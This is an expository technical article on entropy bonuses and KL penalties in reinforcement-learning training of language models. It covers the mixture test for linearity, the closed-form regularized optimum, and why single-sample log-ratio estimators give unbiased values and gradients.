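# Entropy and KL regularizers: non-linear in the policy, yet estimable from single samples

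## Policies, expected reward, entropy and KL divergence

Entropy and KL regularizers are terms that developers add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. During training, the model generates outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called its reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. An entropy bonus is larger when the model spreads its probability over many outputs. A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before the reinforcement learning began. Developers add this penalty because optimizing too hard for reward can make the model produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the KL penalty the most popular regularizer in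 training on human preferences, though many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems now switch it off.

Entropy and KL divergence depend on the model's whole distribution over outputs, whereas a reward depends on a single output. No one can write out the whole distribution, so developers estimate both quantities from sampled outputs. For KL divergence, they usually use one of three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3.

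### Policies and log-probabilities

Given a prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler picks one, and the process repeats until the output ends. The probability of the complete output y is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The policy π is the resulting probability distribution over all complete outputs, and the model's parameters θ determine it. Each prompt has its own distribution, but the formulas below leave out the prompt because they hold for one fixed prompt.

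Software works with logarithms because products of many small probabilities soon become too small to store. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605 (all logarithms here are natural). Finding this log-probability takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computed the token probabilities to generate the output. Finding the output's log-probability under the reference policy π_ref takes one extra step. Lambert's example code runs the same tokens through the reference model in a single pass, with no new sampling, and adds up their log-probabilities.

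So we can compute π(y) and π_ref(y) for any particular y, but summing over every y is impractical. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that with V tokens in the vocabulary and outputs up to T tokens long, there are on the order of V^T possible outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of ten tokens give about 10^47. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, also assumes that one can evaluate both probabilities at any point but cannot carry out the sum.

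### Expected reward and the REINFORCE gradient

The basic objective of reinforcement learning is the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y) R(y),

where R(y) is the reward of output y and the sum runs over all outputs. Nobody computes this sum either. If the outputs come from π itself, though, the average of their rewards estimates it, because probable outputs turn up in proportion to their probability.

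Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Three lines turn that gradient into an average over sampled outputs:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y)

= Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

= E_{y∼π}[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The first line uses the fact that R(y) does not depend on θ. The second uses the chain rule, by which ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The third rewrites a probability-weighted sum as an expectation, E, over outputs sampled from π. The vector ∇log π(y) is called the score of the output, and it gives a direction in which to change θ to make that output more probable. To estimate the gradient, one samples an output and multiplies its score by its reward. This requires the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a human rater or a program that checks a proof.

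This is the score-function gradient, better known as REINFORCE, after the family of algorithms that Williams introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Williams's update multiplies the score by r − b, where r is the reward and b is a baseline that must not depend on the sampled output. Williams proved that, with one learning rate α for all parameters, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward for any such baseline.

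The baseline drops out because the score averages to zero:

E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to one, so changing the parameters can only move probability from some outputs to others. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore does not change the expected gradient. The derivations of the entropy and KL divergence gradients use the sum-to-one identity several times.

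### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule for guessing some quantity from random samples. Its bias is the difference between the average of its guesses and the true value, and its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Averaging over n independent samples divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. Even an unbiased estimator can produce a guess that is far from the true value. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines unbiasedness for REINFORCE as an average over batches collected by the current policy, and notes that any one finite batch can miss the true gradient.

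A policy with only two outputs, A and B, illustrates both properties. Let a single parameter θ set the probability of A through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The score is then 1 − p when the sample is A and −p when it is B, and its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The expected reward is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 at p = 0.5. Without a baseline, the one-sample estimate at p = 0.5 is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which averages to 0.25 although neither sample gives that value. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the estimate 0.5 × 0.5 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) for B, which is 0.25 in both cases. Baselines do not remove all the variance in real problems, but they reduce it for the same reason.

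### Entropy and KL divergence

The Shannon entropy of a policy,

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y),

measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. (Outputs with zero probability contribute zero.) A policy that always gives the same output has entropy 0. Two equally likely outputs give log 2 = 0.693, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.325. Entropy also has a meaning in data compression, which the RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* uses to explain it: H(π) is the shortest average code length that any code can achieve for outputs drawn from π.

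KL divergence compares two distributions, and their order matters. The reverse KL divergence averages over the trained policy,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)],

and the forward KL divergence averages over the reference,

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y)/π(y)].

Both divergences are zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Each is the extra length that results from compressing outputs of one distribution with a code built for the other. The names vary between papers. Lambert uses them as here, but Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse", so it is safest to check which distribution comes first in the formula.

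The two directions can give very different values. Suppose the reference puts probability 0.5 on each of A and B, and the policy puts 0.9 on A. The reverse divergence is 0.368 and the forward divergence is 0.511. As the policy's probability of A approaches 1, the reverse divergence rises toward 0.693, while the forward divergence grows without limit because B still has probability 0.5 under the reference. In general, the reverse divergence is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference, and the forward divergence is large when the policy puts very little on outputs that are likely under the reference.

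Language-model training usually penalizes the reverse KL divergence. Much of its appeal is that it is an average over the policy's own outputs, which are already being generated for REINFORCE. Its exact value is impractical to compute for the reason given above. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the exact computation for two arbitrary language models as intractable, which is why practitioners use sampling instead.

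If the reference policy is uniform over N outputs, then π_ref(y) = 1/N for every y, and the reverse KL divergence equals log N − H(π). An entropy bonus is therefore a reverse KL penalty toward the uniform policy, up to a constant, so most results about one also apply to the other.

### The mixture test

A functional is a rule that assigns one number to a whole probability distribution. Expected reward, entropy and KL divergence from a fixed reference are all functionals of π. Expected reward is the only linear one among them, and a simple test separates it from the rest. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and mix them: with probability λ sample from π₁, otherwise from π₂. A functional F is linear if its value at the mixture always equals the mixture of its values,

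F(λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂) = λF(π₁) + (1 − λ)F(π₂).

Apply this to the policies "always A" and "always B", mixed evenly, with rewards of 1 and 0 and an even reference.

| Functional | Always A | Always B | Average of the two | Value at the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Reverse KL to the reference | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

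Expected reward is linear in the policy, but entropy and reverse KL are not. Suppose two deterministic policies choose different outputs. Each has zero entropy, but their equal mixture has the maximum entropy possible over two outputs. Reverse KL deviates from linearity in the opposite direction, with the mixture falling below the average of the two policies instead of above it. If the reference is the equal mixture, each deterministic policy has the maximum possible KL divergence from it, while the mixture has zero.

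Any policy is a mixture of policies of the form "always y", with weights π(y). A functional that passes the test must therefore equal Σ_y π(y)R(y), where R(y) is its value at "always y". So the linear functionals are exactly the expected rewards, and a functional that fails the test is not the expected value of any fixed reward. Entropy, for example, is 0 for both "always A" and "always B", so a fixed reward that reproduced these values would have to be 0 for both A and B. Its average under the even mixture would then also be 0, but the entropy of that mixture is 0.693.

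"Linear" here means linear in the policy π, not in the parameters θ. A neural network's output probabilities depend non-linearly on its parameters, so neither expected reward nor entropy is linear in θ.

Researchers also distinguish linear from non-linear objectives in other areas of reinforcement learning. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) calls the standard problem "Linear RL" because its objective is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. (For one prompt, with the complete output as the only action, that measure is π.) Imitation and pure exploration fall outside Linear RL, and the standard tools do not carry over to them trivially, but the paper derives a policy gradient for the general case. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function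 Approximation* (2026) studies concave objectives, such as entropy, whose value at a mixture is never below the mixture of the values. For language models, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, contrast expected reward, which is linear in π, with the reward after a further selection step, such as keeping the best of several sampled responses, which is non-linear in π.

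### How a non-linear term changes the optimum

Expected reward is a weighted average of rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest reward. A policy that always gives the same highest-reward output reaches this maximum, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. If several outputs share the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the practical result distribution collapse. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which the models' fluency and diversity fell. They also argue that better rewards or exploration would not remove the problem, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would be maximized by always producing the single best text, and people do not want a model that can write only one text.

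Now subtract the penalty, with a coefficient β > 0 that sets its strength:

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The optimum has a closed form,

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, put both terms of J_β under one sum and pull out −β:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt).

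The policy now appears only in the last term, a KL divergence that reaches its minimum, zero, when π = π_opt. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proves the result this way. *EXACT* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and shows that the maximizer is unique because the objective is strictly concave. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence. If π_ref is uniform, the formula also covers the entropy bonus, and π_opt is proportional to exp(R(y)/β). *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) develops that case for sequences of actions, where maximizing reward plus entropy also amounts to minimizing a KL divergence.

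In the two-output example with β = 1, the weights are 0.5e for A and 0.5 for B, so the optimal probability of A is e/(e + 1) = 0.731. The objective is then 0.620, compared with 1 − 0.693 = 0.307 for always choosing A and 0.5 for staying at the reference. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the optimal probability of A to 0.99995, which is close to collapse, while raising β to 10 lowers it to 0.525. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any β, however high its reward.

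A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as βπ_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), where the constant λ again makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, the probability of A is 0.707, close to the 0.731 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.1, the probability of B is 0.0475, about a thousand times its value under the reverse penalty. Code that follows the gradient of the wrong divergence can therefore look fine under strong regularization while moving toward a different policy.

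In practice, developers often treat the reverse KL penalty as part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues write the regularized objective as the expected value of an adjusted reward,

R(y) + β [log π_ref(y) − log π(y)],

and the algebra is correct. But this adjusted reward contains π. In the example with β = 1, output A is worth 1 while the policy equals the reference, 0.620 at the optimum and 0.307 once the policy always chooses A. The REINFORCE derivation began by assuming that the reward does not depend on the parameters, and this one does. Takakura and colleagues hold that non-linearity rules out the direct use of standard algorithms such as PPO and GRPO on their own objective. Yet the ordinary objective that developers do optimize with those algorithms often contains a KL term, which fails the mixture test as plainly as anything can. Why can they train a non-linear term as if it were a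 reward?

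## Estimating entropy and KL from one output and its log-probability

Single-sample estimation works partly because a language model supplies the log-probability of every output it generates. Developers can use that one number to estimate the entropy or reverse KL divergence of the whole distribution without bias, even though both are sums over every possible output. Estimating the gradient takes a further argument, which builds on the value estimate.

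### Outputs without probabilities

Suppose an observer can draw outputs from π but never learns their probabilities under π. The observer does know everything about an output that doesn't depend on π, such as its reward and its probability under the reference policy. Which functionals of π can the observer estimate from n independent draws without bias for every π?

From n draws alone, only polynomials of degree at most n in the probabilities π(y) have unbiased estimators. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) uses this fact to show that entropy has no unbiased estimator, and remarks that information theorists seemed to know the result already but that it had apparently never appeared in print. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2016) states the general theorem, including the converse that every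 polynomial of degree at most n has an unbiased estimator from n draws.

The proof is short. Call the observer's estimate T(y₁, …, y_n), where y₁ to y_n are the drawn outputs. Its average is

E[T] = Σ π(y₁) π(y₂) ⋯ π(y_n) T(y₁, …, y_n),

summed over all possible sequences of n outputs. The observer does not know π, so each value of T is a fixed number, and E[T] is a polynomial of degree at most n. For the other direction, take a product such as π(a)π(b). This is the probability that the first draw is a and the second is b, so an estimate of 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise has the right average. Weighted sums of such estimates give every polynomial of degree up to n.

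With a single draw and no probability, the observer can estimate only polynomials of degree one. Each of these is an expected reward, Σ_y π(y)R(y), because any constant term can be added to every reward instead. These are exactly the functionals that pass the mixture test. With a second draw, the observer can also estimate some non-linear functionals, such as the collision probability Σ_y π(y)², the chance that two independent outputs are identical. The estimate is 1 if the two draws match and 0 if they differ.

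No fixed number of draws is enough to estimate entropy without bias if the estimator uses only the outputs and not their probabilities. Take a policy with two outputs, one of which has probability p. The expected value of any such estimator is a polynomial in p, so its slope is bounded between 0 and 1. The slope of the entropy is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so entropy is not a polynomial. Reverse KL can't be estimated this way either, because it equals −H(π) − Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y) and the second term is linear in π.

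The entropy of the observed frequencies can be a heavily biased estimate of the true entropy. With one draw, it is always 0. With two draws from an even choice between A and B, it is 0 when the draws match and 0.693 when they differ, so it averages 0.347, half the true value.

A series for the logarithm, −log x = Σ (1 − x)^k / k, shows what the observer misses. Substituting it into the definition of entropy gives

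H(π) = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k) Σ_y π(y)(1 − π(y))^k.

*Simple, Efficient Entropy Estimation using Harmonic Numbers* (Mesner, 2025) reviews an earlier estimator built on this series. The inner sum is the probability that k further draws all differ from the first, and it is a polynomial of degree k + 1, so from n draws the observer can estimate the first n − 1 terms without bias, but not the rest. If π is uniform over 10^47 outputs, the earlier figure for ten-token texts, 1,000 draws will almost never include a repeat. The first 999 terms then add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999, or about 7.5, whereas the true entropy is 108.2.

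A biased estimate would still be useful if its error were small, but that takes an enormous number of draws. Wu and Yang show that for N possible outputs, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to constant factors,

(N / (n log N))² + (log N)² / n,

where the first term comes from bias and the second from variance. Unless n is at least of order N/log N, no method can make the error small for every distribution. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, independently reached the same rate with an estimator that does not need to know N. They also found that the observed-frequency method needs order N draws, so the best methods save only a logarithmic factor.

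For ten-token texts, N/log N is about 10^45, and most outputs in training are far longer. This is a worst-case figure. A trained model may put nearly all its probability on a much smaller set of outputs, in which case fewer draws would be enough, but the observer has no good way to find that out. Jafarov (2016), in *The Query Complexity of Estimating Entropy*, gives a proof that an entropy estimator loses nothing by ignoring which outputs appeared and recording only how many appeared once, how many twice, and so on. If a thousand draws are all different, any more widely spread policy would almost certainly produce the same record of a thousand outputs appearing once each.

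### Waiting for a repeat

The polynomial theorem assumes that someone fixes the number of draws in advance. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, drop that assumption and obtain an entropy estimator with no bias at all. Draw an output y, then keep drawing until y comes up again. If this takes K further draws, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1),

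or 0 if K = 1. The term 1/k is in the sum only when the first k further draws all missed y, which has probability (1 − π(y))^k. So for a given y the estimate averages Σ (1 − π(y))^k / k, which is the series for −log π(y). Averaging over y then gives the entropy.

The number of draws has to depend on the observed outcomes. Wu and Yang point out that entropy still has no unbiased estimator when the number is sampled beforehand from a Poisson distribution.

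Waiting for an output to reappear takes far too long for text. An output with probability π(y) takes 1/π(y) further draws on average to reappear, so the overall average is Σ_y π(y) × 1/π(y), which is the number of outputs that π can produce, however unevenly it spreads its probability. The average is two draws for a policy with two outputs of probability 0.9 and 0.1, and 10^47 draws for a policy that can produce every ten-token text.

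The method is still useful when there are few possible outputs. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) applies it to simulations of human behaviour, where researchers want the log-probability of a person's actual response but can only run the simulator. They draw simulated responses until one matches. The variance of each estimate never exceeds 1.645, however improbable the response.

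They also use a slot machine to explain why logarithms are much harder to estimate than averages. After a hundred losing bets, a gambler knows that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 1%, 0.01% or zero. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of expected winnings, which are proportional to the chance of winning, but it leaves the logarithm of that chance with no lower bound.

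The waiting has only one purpose, which is to estimate −log π(y). A language model computes that number while generating y.

### Samples that reveal their probability

Computer scientists have studied what changes when an algorithm can see probabilities as well as samples. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) defines dual access, in which an algorithm can both draw samples from a distribution and look up the probability of any item. One of its examples is Google's published counts of five-word sequences, where anyone can draw a sequence from the underlying texts and look up its frequency. *Probability–Revealing Samples* (Onak and Sun, 2018) introduces a weaker model in which each sample comes with its probability, but the algorithm can't look up the probability of any other item.

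A language model offers dual access, since we can compute π(y) for any particular y, but entropy estimation does not need this extra power. Canonne and Rubinfeld's entropy algorithm looks up the probabilities of only the items it has drawn, so it also works with probability-revealing samples. It averages −log π(y) over the draws. By the definition of entropy,

E_{y∼π}[ −log π(y) ] = H(π),

and so a single draw already gives an unbiased estimate. The polynomial theorem does not forbid this, because it assumed that the estimate for a given output is a fixed number. Here the estimate for the same output changes whenever its probability changes.

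The saving in draws is huge. To estimate the entropy to within ±Δ with high probability, Canonne and Rubinfeld need on the order of (log(N/Δ))²/Δ² draws. Caferov, Kaya, O'Donnell and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Bounds for Estimating Entropy with PMF Queries*, proved that no algorithm with dual access can do better in general, apart from constant factors. For 10^47 possible outputs and an error of at most 1, the formula gives about 12,000 draws, compared with about 10^45 for an observer without probabilities. (Both figures leave out the constants, which cannot close a gap of that size.)

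The probabilities need not be exact either. If every reported probability is within 1% of the truth, the average of −log π(y) shifts by no more than about 0.01, and Canonne and Rubinfeld show that their algorithm tolerates such errors. The error can be much larger for long texts, because errors in the tokens' log-probabilities add up. If each token's probability is off by 0.1% in the same direction, the log-probability of a thousand-token text is off by about 1.

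### The one-sample criterion

Which other functionals can one output and its probability estimate? Let g(y, π(y)) be any estimator that uses the sampled output, its probability under π, and fixed facts about it such as R(y) or π_ref(y). Its average is

E_{y∼π}[ g(y, π(y)) ] = Σ_y π(y) g(y, π(y)).

Each term in this sum depends only on one output and its probability. A functional is separable if it has this form, Σ_y f_y(π(y)), where the function f_y can differ between outputs. So we can estimate only separable functionals from one output and its probability.

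Conversely, take a separable functional in which f_y(0) = 0 for every output. The estimator

g(y, π(y)) = f_y(π(y)) / π(y)

has the right average, because the π(y) in front of it cancels the denominator. Dividing a sampled item's value by its probability is an old way to estimate a sum, and *Better Sum Estimation via Weighted Sampling* (2021) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Canonne and Rubinfeld treat averages of this kind, with g bounded, as the characteristic strength of dual access.

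The condition f_y(0) = 0 is needed because an output with zero probability never appears in a sample, so the estimator cannot include its term. If f_y(0) is some other finite number, we can subtract it from the term for y. For example, the squared distance Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))² has f_y(0) = π_ref(y)². Subtracting this from each term gives a functional that meets the condition and differs from the original by Σ_y π_ref(y)². This sum does not depend on π, so removing it does not change which policy is best, even if the sum cannot be computed. The subtraction does not work if f_y(0) is infinite.

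The table applies the criterion to the two-output example, where the policy gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The ratio ρ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y) is 0.556 for A and 5 for B.

| Functional | Estimate from one output | If A | If B | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −log π(y) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Reverse KL | log π(y) − log π_ref(y) | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
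| Collision probability | π(y) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Total variation distance | 1 − ρ(y) if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Forward KL | ρ(y) log ρ(y) | −0.327 | 8.047 | 0.511 |

The entropy and reverse KL averages match the values computed directly from the definitions. Reverse KL also requires π_ref(y), which is fixed for a given output. Its estimator is the log-ratio, better known as k1. If the policy can produce an output that has zero probability under the reference, the true divergence is infinite, and the estimate becomes infinite once that output is sampled.

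Estimating the collision probability took two draws without probabilities, but takes only one when the draw comes with its probability. The logarithm of the collision probability is not separable, so it cannot be estimated from one output. Canonne and Rubinfeld first use the method to estimate total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. The estimates always lie between 0 and 1, so the number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of possible outputs.

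The table's estimator for forward KL is unbiased as long as π can produce every output that π_ref can. But forward KL goes to infinity as π(y) goes to 0 for any output y that the reference can produce. If the policy always gives A, for example, the forward KL is infinite, but every sample is A, with ρ = 0.5, so every estimate is 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.347, and drawing more samples does not help.

A neural network normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. But tiny probabilities are almost as bad. If the policy gives B a probability of one in a million, the forward divergence is 6.2. The estimate is still −0.347 on nearly every draw, and about once in a million draws it is 6.6 million. The estimate is correct on average, but a training batch of a few thousand outputs will almost never include one of those rare draws.

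### Precision

An unbiased estimator can therefore be useless, so the variance of −log π(y) also matters. Information theorists call this variance the varentropy, which *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020) defines as the variance of an outcome's information content. A uniform policy has zero varentropy because every output has probability 1/N, so a single draw gives the entropy, log N, exactly. For the 0.9 to 0.1 policy, the variance is 0.434 and the standard deviation is 0.659, about twice the entropy. Averaging over 100 outputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.066.

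For a given number of possible outputs, the variance of −log π(y) is bounded even though −log π(y) itself has no upper limit, because very improbable outputs are very rarely drawn. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (2013) proves a tight bound that depends only on the number of possible outputs. The variance is largest when the policy puts a large share of probability on one output and divides the rest evenly among the others. With three outputs, the maximum occurs at probabilities of about 0.877, 0.062 and 0.062.

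As the number of outputs N grows, the favoured output's probability in the worst case falls toward one half. At exactly one half, −log π(y) is log 2 if the draw is the favoured output and log(2(N − 1)) otherwise, so its variance is (log(N − 1))²/4. For 10^47 outputs, the standard deviation is 54. Averaging over a batch of 10,000 outputs reduces it to 0.54, in line with the 12,000 draws from the general bound.

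The plain average of −log π(y) puts no upper limit on individual estimates. Canonne and Rubinfeld's algorithm adds one by setting the estimate to zero for any output whose probability is below a very low threshold. This biases the average downward by at most Δ/2, but the limit makes large errors in the batch average exponentially unlikely as the batch grows.

Knowing the probabilities does not reduce the variance in the long run. Mesner proves that an estimator that uses only outputs eventually has a variance of Var[log π(y)]/n, the same as averaging −log π(y) over n draws, provided that the probabilities of rare outputs fall off fast enough. Using the log-probability removes the output-only estimator's bias, which dominates its error until the number of draws is very large, and always dominates for text.

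Some functionals are hard to estimate even when the probabilities are available. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (Narayanan and Tětek, 2022) discusses 1/π(y), an unbiased one-draw estimate of the number of outputs that π can produce. Its variance can be arbitrarily large because a single extremely improbable output can inflate it.

The estimate of the collision probability, π(y), always lies between 0 and 1, so its absolute error is small. But for text the collision probability is itself tiny, so the relative error can be enormous. Suppose π is uniform over N outputs except for one favoured output with probability 1/√N. That output doubles the collision probability by adding 1/N to it, but appears only once in every √N draws. Caferov and colleagues prove that estimating the logarithm of the collision probability to a fixed accuracy requires on the order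 of √N queries, which is about 3 × 10^23 for ten-token texts.

Reverse KL has a milder version of this problem, and it appears in ordinary training. When the policy is close to the reference, the log-ratios have a small variance, and the divergence is only about half that variance, which makes it much smaller than their standard deviation. If a policy gives A probability 0.55 against an even reference, the reverse KL divergence is 0.0050 and the standard deviation of the one-output estimate is 0.0998, about 20 times as large. Nearly half of the estimates are negative, although the divergence never is. Averaging alone would take about 40,000 outputs to bring the standard deviation down to a tenth of the true value, so practitioners look for estimators with less variance, such as k3.

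## Differentiating entropy and KL from one output

Training requires the gradient of the entropy or KL term, and an unbiased estimate of a term's value does not always yield an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Updating the model's parameters changes both which outputs the model tends to sample and the log-probability used in the estimate for each output. For entropy and reverse KL, the second effect averages to zero, so developers can treat the log-ratio as a reward even though it depends on the policy.

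### The first variation

Start with a policy π and mix in a small share ε of another policy π′. If F is a smooth functional, its rate of change at ε = 0 is a weighted sum over outputs:

d/dε F((1 − ε)π + επ′) = Σ_y δF(y) [π′(y) − π(y)].

The function δF(y) is the first variation of F at π. With finitely many outputs, it is the partial derivative of F with respect to π(y). Takakura and colleagues define it this way for language models. In *Probability Functional Descent*, Chu, Blanchet and Glynn (2019) use the statistical term, influence function. Adding the same constant to δF(y) for every output does not affect F's rate of change from π toward π′, because π′ − π sums to zero. If π′ always outputs y, this rate is δF(y) minus the average of δF under π. So F rises when a little probability moves to an output whose first variation is above average.

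The gradient then follows from the chain rule:

∇F(π) = Σ_y δF(y) ∇π(y) = E_{y∼π}[ δF(y) ∇log π(y) ].

This is the REINFORCE gradient with the first variation in place of the reward. Chu and colleagues prove a general version that also covers continuous outputs. They hold the first variation fixed during differentiation, even though it depends on the policy.

The partial derivative of expected reward, Σ_y π(y)R(y), with respect to π(y) is R(y). The same derivative of entropy, −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), is −log π(y) − 1, and that of reverse KL is log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1. The −1 and +1 are the same for every output, so they drop out of the average gradient, as a baseline does.

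In the two-output example, the score is 1 − p for A and −p for B, and the gradient with respect to θ reduces to p(1 − p)[δF(A) − δF(B)]. The table gives the values at p = 0.9, with a uniform reference policy and rewards of 1 and 0.

| Functional | First variation | At A | At B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | R(y) | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Entropy | −log π(y) − 1 | −0.895 | 1.303 | −0.198 |
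| Reverse KL | log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1 | 1.588 | −0.609 | 0.198 |
| Collision probability | 2π(y) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| Forward KL | −ρ(y) | −0.556 | −5 | 0.400 |

All five functionals are separable, and the first variation of a separable functional Σ_y f_y(π(y)) is the derivative of f_y at π(y). This derivative depends only on the output and its own probability, so one sampled output gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. For other functionals, the first variation usually also depends on the probabilities of other outputs. For example, the logarithm of the collision probability has the first variation 2π(y)/Σ_z π(z)², and one output and its probability don't determine the sum in the denominator. Takakura and colleagues estimate such first variations from several sampled responses, eight per prompt in their experiments.

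Because constants drop out, we need to know the reference probabilities only up to a common factor. Statisticians use this in variational inference to fit a manageable distribution to a Bayesian posterior whose normalizing constant they cannot compute. Chu and colleagues show that the usual method there applies the same gradient rule to a reverse KL divergence, leaving out the unknown constant. Similarly, maximizing the regularized objective moves the policy toward π_opt without computing the constant Z in the formula for π_opt.

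### Two parts of the gradient

The product rule gives the same gradients by a different route, and it separates the two effects of changing the parameters. Let g(y) be any quantity that may depend on the parameters, such as a single-sample estimate of KL. Then

∇E_{y∼π}[g(y)] = Σ_y g(y) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) ∇g(y)

= E_{y∼π}[ g(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E_{y∼π}[ ∇g(y) ].

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call this the generalized policy gradient theorem. The first part, the score term, comes from the change in what the model samples. The second, the integrand term, comes from the change in the averaged quantity itself. Tang and Munos call it the "path-wise" derivative. An ordinary reward does not depend on the parameters, so its integrand term is zero and only the REINFORCE gradient remains.

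Now let g be the log-ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The reference is fixed, so the gradient of the log-ratio is ∇log π(y), the score, and the score averages to zero. The integrand term therefore vanishes, and

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ].

The same argument works for entropy, with −log π(y) in place of the log-ratio.

The integrand term also produces the +1 in the first variation. If a separable functional is the average of g(y, π(y)), each output contributes p g(y, p), where p = π(y). Its derivative with respect to p is g + p g′, where g′ = ∂g/∂p. The score term gives g, and the integrand term gives p g′. For a logarithm, p g′ = p × 1/p = 1 for every p, so it acts as a baseline and drops out.

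### Using the log-ratio as a reward

To apply the KL penalty, a developer can subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward and then treat the result as a plain number. Training software computes gradients automatically by differentiating a formula that the developer writes, called the loss. A "stop-gradient" instruction makes the software treat part of that formula as a constant. Tang and Munos write the KL part of the loss as

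sg(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) × log π(y),

where sg marks the constant part. Differentiating this gives the log-ratio times the score, which is the right gradient on average. An estimator used as a constant multiplier in this way is "in the reward". If the software differentiates the estimator itself, the estimator is "in the loss".

Putting the log-ratio in the loss gives only the integrand term. For p = 0.9, its derivative is 0.1 when the sample is A and −0.9 when it is B, which averages to zero. The derivative does not depend on the reference policy, so these updates only add noise and cannot pull the policy toward the reference.

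Tang and Munos tested this on a policy with 100 possible outputs. They started it at a random distance from the reference and updated it using four samples at a time, with no reward, so the only objective was to reduce the KL divergence. The divergence fell when they used the log-ratio as a constant multiplier, but rose over time when they differentiated the log-ratio directly, probably because the noise made the parameters drift.

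A developer has to recompute the log-ratio as the policy changes, because the first variation describes F only near the current policy. Suppose the developer wants to maximize entropy starting from p = 0.9, where −log π is 0.105 for A and 2.303 for B. If these numbers stayed fixed, they would be an ordinary reward, and the best policy would be "always B", which has zero entropy. Recomputing them as the policy changes raises the value for A and lowers the value for B until both equal 0.693 at p = 0.5, where the gradient is zero.

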